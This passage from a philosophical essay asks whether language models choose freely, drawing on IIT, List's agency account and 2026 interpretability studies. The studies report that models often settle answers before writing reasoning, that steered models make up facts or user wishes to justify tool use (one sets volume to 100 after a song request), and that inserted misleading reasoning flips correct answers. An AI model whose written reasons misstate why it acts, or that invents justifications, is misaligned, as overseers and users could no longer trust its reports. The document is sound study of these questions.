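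These variations complicate forecasting but don't prevent it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem", and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that keeps the order of addition the same on different chips. Forecasting a whole conversation is harder because the forecaster also needs to know what the user will type.

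A forecast of this kind is a shortcut in Tononi's sense but not in Lloyd's, because the forecaster does all the computation that the model does. You can often make a high-level forecast as well. If you mention in your question that North provides four meals per dollar and South provides three, you can guess "North" without a copy of the model.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that drawing tokens at random does not make a model the author of what it writes. That is right, just as landing on red at random does not mean a roulette ball chose red. Keshet points out that a learned mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes how the model works. But a good enough model of your neurons would describe you just as fully, so having such a description can't be what distinguishes the machine from you.

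The rest of Keshet's case doesn't depend on prediction. Keshet holds that responsibility requires thoughts that have meaning in their own right and a self that stands behind its commitments. On this view, the model's words are about charities only because people use them that way, just as people use marks on a map to stand for towns.

### The 117 gates

Supporters of IIT also deny that a language model on an ordinary computer chooses anything, but they base this on how the computer is wired. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares small systems of logic gates with a simple computer that simulates them. A logic gate, like the lamps X and Y, is on or off depending on its inputs.

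Tononi and colleagues describe a system of four gates that form one irreducible whole, and a computer of 117 gates that reproduces everything the original system does. Yet by IIT's measure the computer as a whole has no integrated information, because one can divide it without weakening its power over its own future. It breaks up into fragments, such as the clock and the memory registers, each with a little integrated information.

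The computer stores the simulated system's rules in its memory, so you can simulate a different system by loading different rules, without changing the wiring. The fragments are therefore the same whatever the computer simulates. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could reproduce your behaviour, possibly even by simulating your neurons, without having your experience.

Tononi and colleagues apply this to free will. If the computer doesn't exist as a single thing, it can't cause or be responsible for anything, however intelligently it acts. The four gates don't have free will either, since they can't imagine alternatives or weigh reasons. Tononi and colleagues set aside quantum computers and neuromorphic ones, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons.

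Under integrated information theory (IIT), being made of silicon does not rule out consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *AI and Consciousness* describes IIT as potentially more liberal than its rivals, since it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious.

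Suppose two delivery robots run the same software, one on ordinary chips and the other on chips wired like a brain. Both wait at the kerb because a child is crossing, and both would have gone ahead if the road had been clear. According to integrated information theory (IIT), at most the second robot decided to wait. No test of their behaviour could reveal the difference. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a system in which signals flow only one way can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs but has no integrated information.

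The gate example is a calculation from IIT's definitions, so it can't be evidence for them. A computational functionalist, who thinks that the right computations are enough for consciousness, can accept every figure in it and still conclude that integrated information measures the wrong thing. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) says that this dispute depends on which theory better explains human consciousness, and that cleverer machines won't settle it. The evidence from human brains does not yet favour the strong version of IIT that this argument requires.

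### Agents as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. List builds on this idea and proposes that an AI system has free will if we can't adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent that has goals, faces options and controls what it does. Free will would belong to the system as a whole, not to its chips, just as we attribute it to a person and not to a brain.

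Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some existing systems pass a similar test. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and adjusts the steps as results come in. One of his examples plays the computer game Minecraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we can understand and predict the latest agents only if we assume they have free will. He calls this functional free will.

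Thermostats and chess computers seem to be a problem for this approach. One could say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder and chooses to switch on the heating. A chess computer examines every legal move and picks the one it scores highest. List replies that we can explain both without mentioning choice. For the chess computer, a rule that gives the next position for each position on the board is enough. He would attribute free will only to a system too complex to explain that way.

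But a language model also follows a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token, and anyone with the weights and the seed can apply it. If talk of choice is unnecessary for the chess computer because its next move can be calculated, it seems unnecessary for the language model too. The same argument would apply to a person whose brain an engineer could simulate.

List can answer that calculating an output doesn't explain it. The calculation gives "North" but doesn't show that the number of meals mattered, or that the answer would have been "South" if South had provided more. This is a good answer, but it applies to the chess computer too, because we learn something when we hear that the computer moved its bishop to protect its queen. The two machines then seem to differ in degree. A sensible defender of the view would accept this and say that an agent has more freedom the wider the range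 of reasons it can respond to.

A further objection is that many AI systems act only when somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that we should see a robot's actions as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List compares such systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is switched off part of the time. He adds that a drone guarding a coastline for months, and dealing with threats nobody had specified, would be taking the initiative. He doesn't conclude that the drone would be to blame for its mistakes, because responsibility also requires an ability to think about right and wrong.

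*Against Coercion* (2026) uses Fischer and Ravizza's vocabulary to argue that current language models already respond to reasons to some extent, since dealing with demanding users requires keeping track of what those users want and why. It asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons couldn't respond to its own. It also holds that a weak form of responsiveness is enough.

Fischer and Ravizza thought that weak responsiveness to reasons was not enough for moral responsibility. They also required people to take responsibility for the process that produces their actions, and training a model to write "I take responsibility" would not obviously meet that requirement. A system can also track a user's reasons without having reasons of its own, as a satnav does when it avoids tolls because the driver wants to.

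### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is asked about the charities and writes "North provides more meals per dollar, so I would choose North". The sentence looks like a report of why the model chose North, but it might be a justification for an answer that the model's internal activity had already determined.

To find out, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions. They recorded each model's internal activity just before the first word of its reasoning, and used a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in such activity, to predict the final answer. They measured the probe's success by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random question the model went on to answer "yes" than to a random question it answered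 "no". Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, were as follows.

| Task | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with it | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
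| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best where the model gained little or nothing from reasoning. It was least reliable on the logic problems in the last row, where reasoning helped this model most, and its AUC there was only about 0.7 for some of the other models.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They compared a probe with another AI model that read the reasoning so far and judged whether it pointed to an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the other model caught up only later. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions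 and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227 respectively.

Researchers can also interrupt a model after each sentence of its reasoning and make it answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). The model's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after settling on its final answer. Stopping the reasoning early saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 2%, so a little of the reasoning that seemed unnecessary was useful.

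Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, doubt that such readings always detect a decision. A model about to write "South" must have some activity that produces the word, even if it mentions South only to reject it. In puzzles with several possible answers, they examined 353 moments just before a model named a wrong one. A probe trained to identify the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

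The pattern reversed when they tested another model on exam questions with a different kind of probe, which predicted the final answer better than the next name. They don't know whether the change of model, questions or probe was responsible. Their objection is strongest against readings taken in the middle of the reasoning. It is weaker against Cox and colleagues, whose probes worked before the model had written any reasoning.

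Even if a model does decide before it writes its reasoning, the decision can come after the reasons for it, as with the brain scans. The model has already processed the whole question when it starts writing. If the question gives the number of meals each charity provides, those numbers may cause the activity that predicts "North". Gemma was 87% accurate on anachronisms without writing any reasoning, which suggests something similar, because it could hardly do so well unless its answers depended on what the sentences said.

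### Pushing the activity towards another answer

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a decision closer to an action, whether to use a software tool. Their probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models and both sets of tasks they tested. They then pushed the models towards using a tool by adding a pattern to their activity, or away from it by subtracting the pattern. The strongest push flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, tasks and direction. A pattern taken from an unrelated decision did not flip any.

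In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without the push, the model explains that it can't play music. After the push, it reasons that the user might want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100.

On one set of tasks, two AI judges classified Qwen3-4B's reasoning in the cases where the push had caused it to start using a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those they found that the reasoning justified using the tool by making up a fact or something the user wanted.

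These experiments show that the early pattern influences the decision and that a model's written reasons can be false, but they don't show that reasons have no effect when nobody interferes. The researchers interfered with the model much as the scientists interfered with Jill when they altered her vote, and a person whose vote had been altered might also invent a reason for it. But if a model declines to use the volume tool despite a strong push, the facts in the question are probably keeping its answer from changing.

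### Changing the written reasons

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly and changed one step of its written reasoning, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks.

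The maths problems were altered in a different way from the rest, so the researchers ran extra tests to separate the effect of the alteration from that of difficulty. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in hard arithmetic, 16 times as often as in school maths. Difficulty here is relative to this model, which normally got 86.5% of the school problems right but only 57.9% of the hardest set.

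On easy problems, a model that disregards the false 7 in the altered step and uses the 2 in the original question is responding to the better reason. On hard problems, the model may need its notes as you need yours for long division. If somebody secretly changed a digit on your paper, you might carry the error through to the end, but that wouldn't mean you were ignoring the numbers.

Cox and colleagues got a more troubling result when they replaced models' written reasoning. When they substituted a row of dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a misleading argument, each of the five models changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models could answer these questions without any written reasoning, but they switched from correct answers to wrong ones when the substituted text argued for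 the opposite.

An AI system's written reasoning can also guide its movement. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a navigation system that writes its reasoning before it acts. The researchers replaced that reasoning with a plausible version that reached the opposite conclusion about direction, and left the camera images and instructions unchanged. The system's performance collapsed, so it was following the text even where the images should have led it to do otherwise.

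By contrast, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that some gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a much cruder morality. If a model doesn't act on a principle it states, that principle is a poor guide to why it chooses as it does.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory calls for a change in the reasons themselves, and none of these changes quite meets that requirement. Suppose a model is told that North provides four meals per dollar and South provides three, and it chooses North because North provides more. The table gives some invented tests.

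| Change | Answer that fits the reasons |
|---|---|
| The question now says that South provides six meals | South |
| The question now says that South has a nicer logo | North |
| Somebody edits the model's notes to say that South provides six, but the question still says three | North |
| Somebody deletes the notes | North |
| Somebody pushes the model's activity towards "South" | North |

The experiments above resemble the last three rows. The first two rows are closer to what a compatibilist wants to know, and they are easy to test. A researcher can keep a language model's weights and seed the same, change "three" to "six", and see whether the choice changes, whereas no one can restore a human donor's brain to yesterday's state and change a single fact. A model that passed thousands of such tests, with reasons of many kinds, would show the sort of pattern that distinguishes the donor from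 the compulsive hand-washer. If a push changed its choice, as in the last row, that would not count heavily against it, since a magnetic pulse can overrule a person too.

### Taking away the seed

Suppose an engineer replaces the model's random seed with a Geiger counter beside a weak radioactive source, and the timing of the clicks determines each draw. On the common reading of quantum mechanics, nobody could compute the model's answer in advance, even with a perfect copy of it. Hardly anyone in this dispute would have a reason to change their mind. IIT's supporters object to the model's wiring, which has not changed. Keshet would still find no commitments behind the words, and List would still have the same goals and options to explain. An incompatibilist could no longer object that only one answer was possible, but would still want to know how a click gives the model any control.

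If engineers moved the model to hardware that formed one irreducible whole, supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would have to ask whether it could now be conscious and choose. A compatibilist who looks only at how the model responds to reasons would see no difference. If tests showed that the model gave the same answer whatever the question said about the charities, that compatibilist would stop calling it an agent, but IIT's supporters would have no reason to change their view of its hardware.

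Even if the model scored perfectly on the same tests, Keshet would say that the number of meals is a reason for the people who wrote the question but only an input for the model. A defender of the model would then have to explain what makes something a reason *for* a system, and whether responding to it in the right way is enough or the system must also be someone who cares about the meals.
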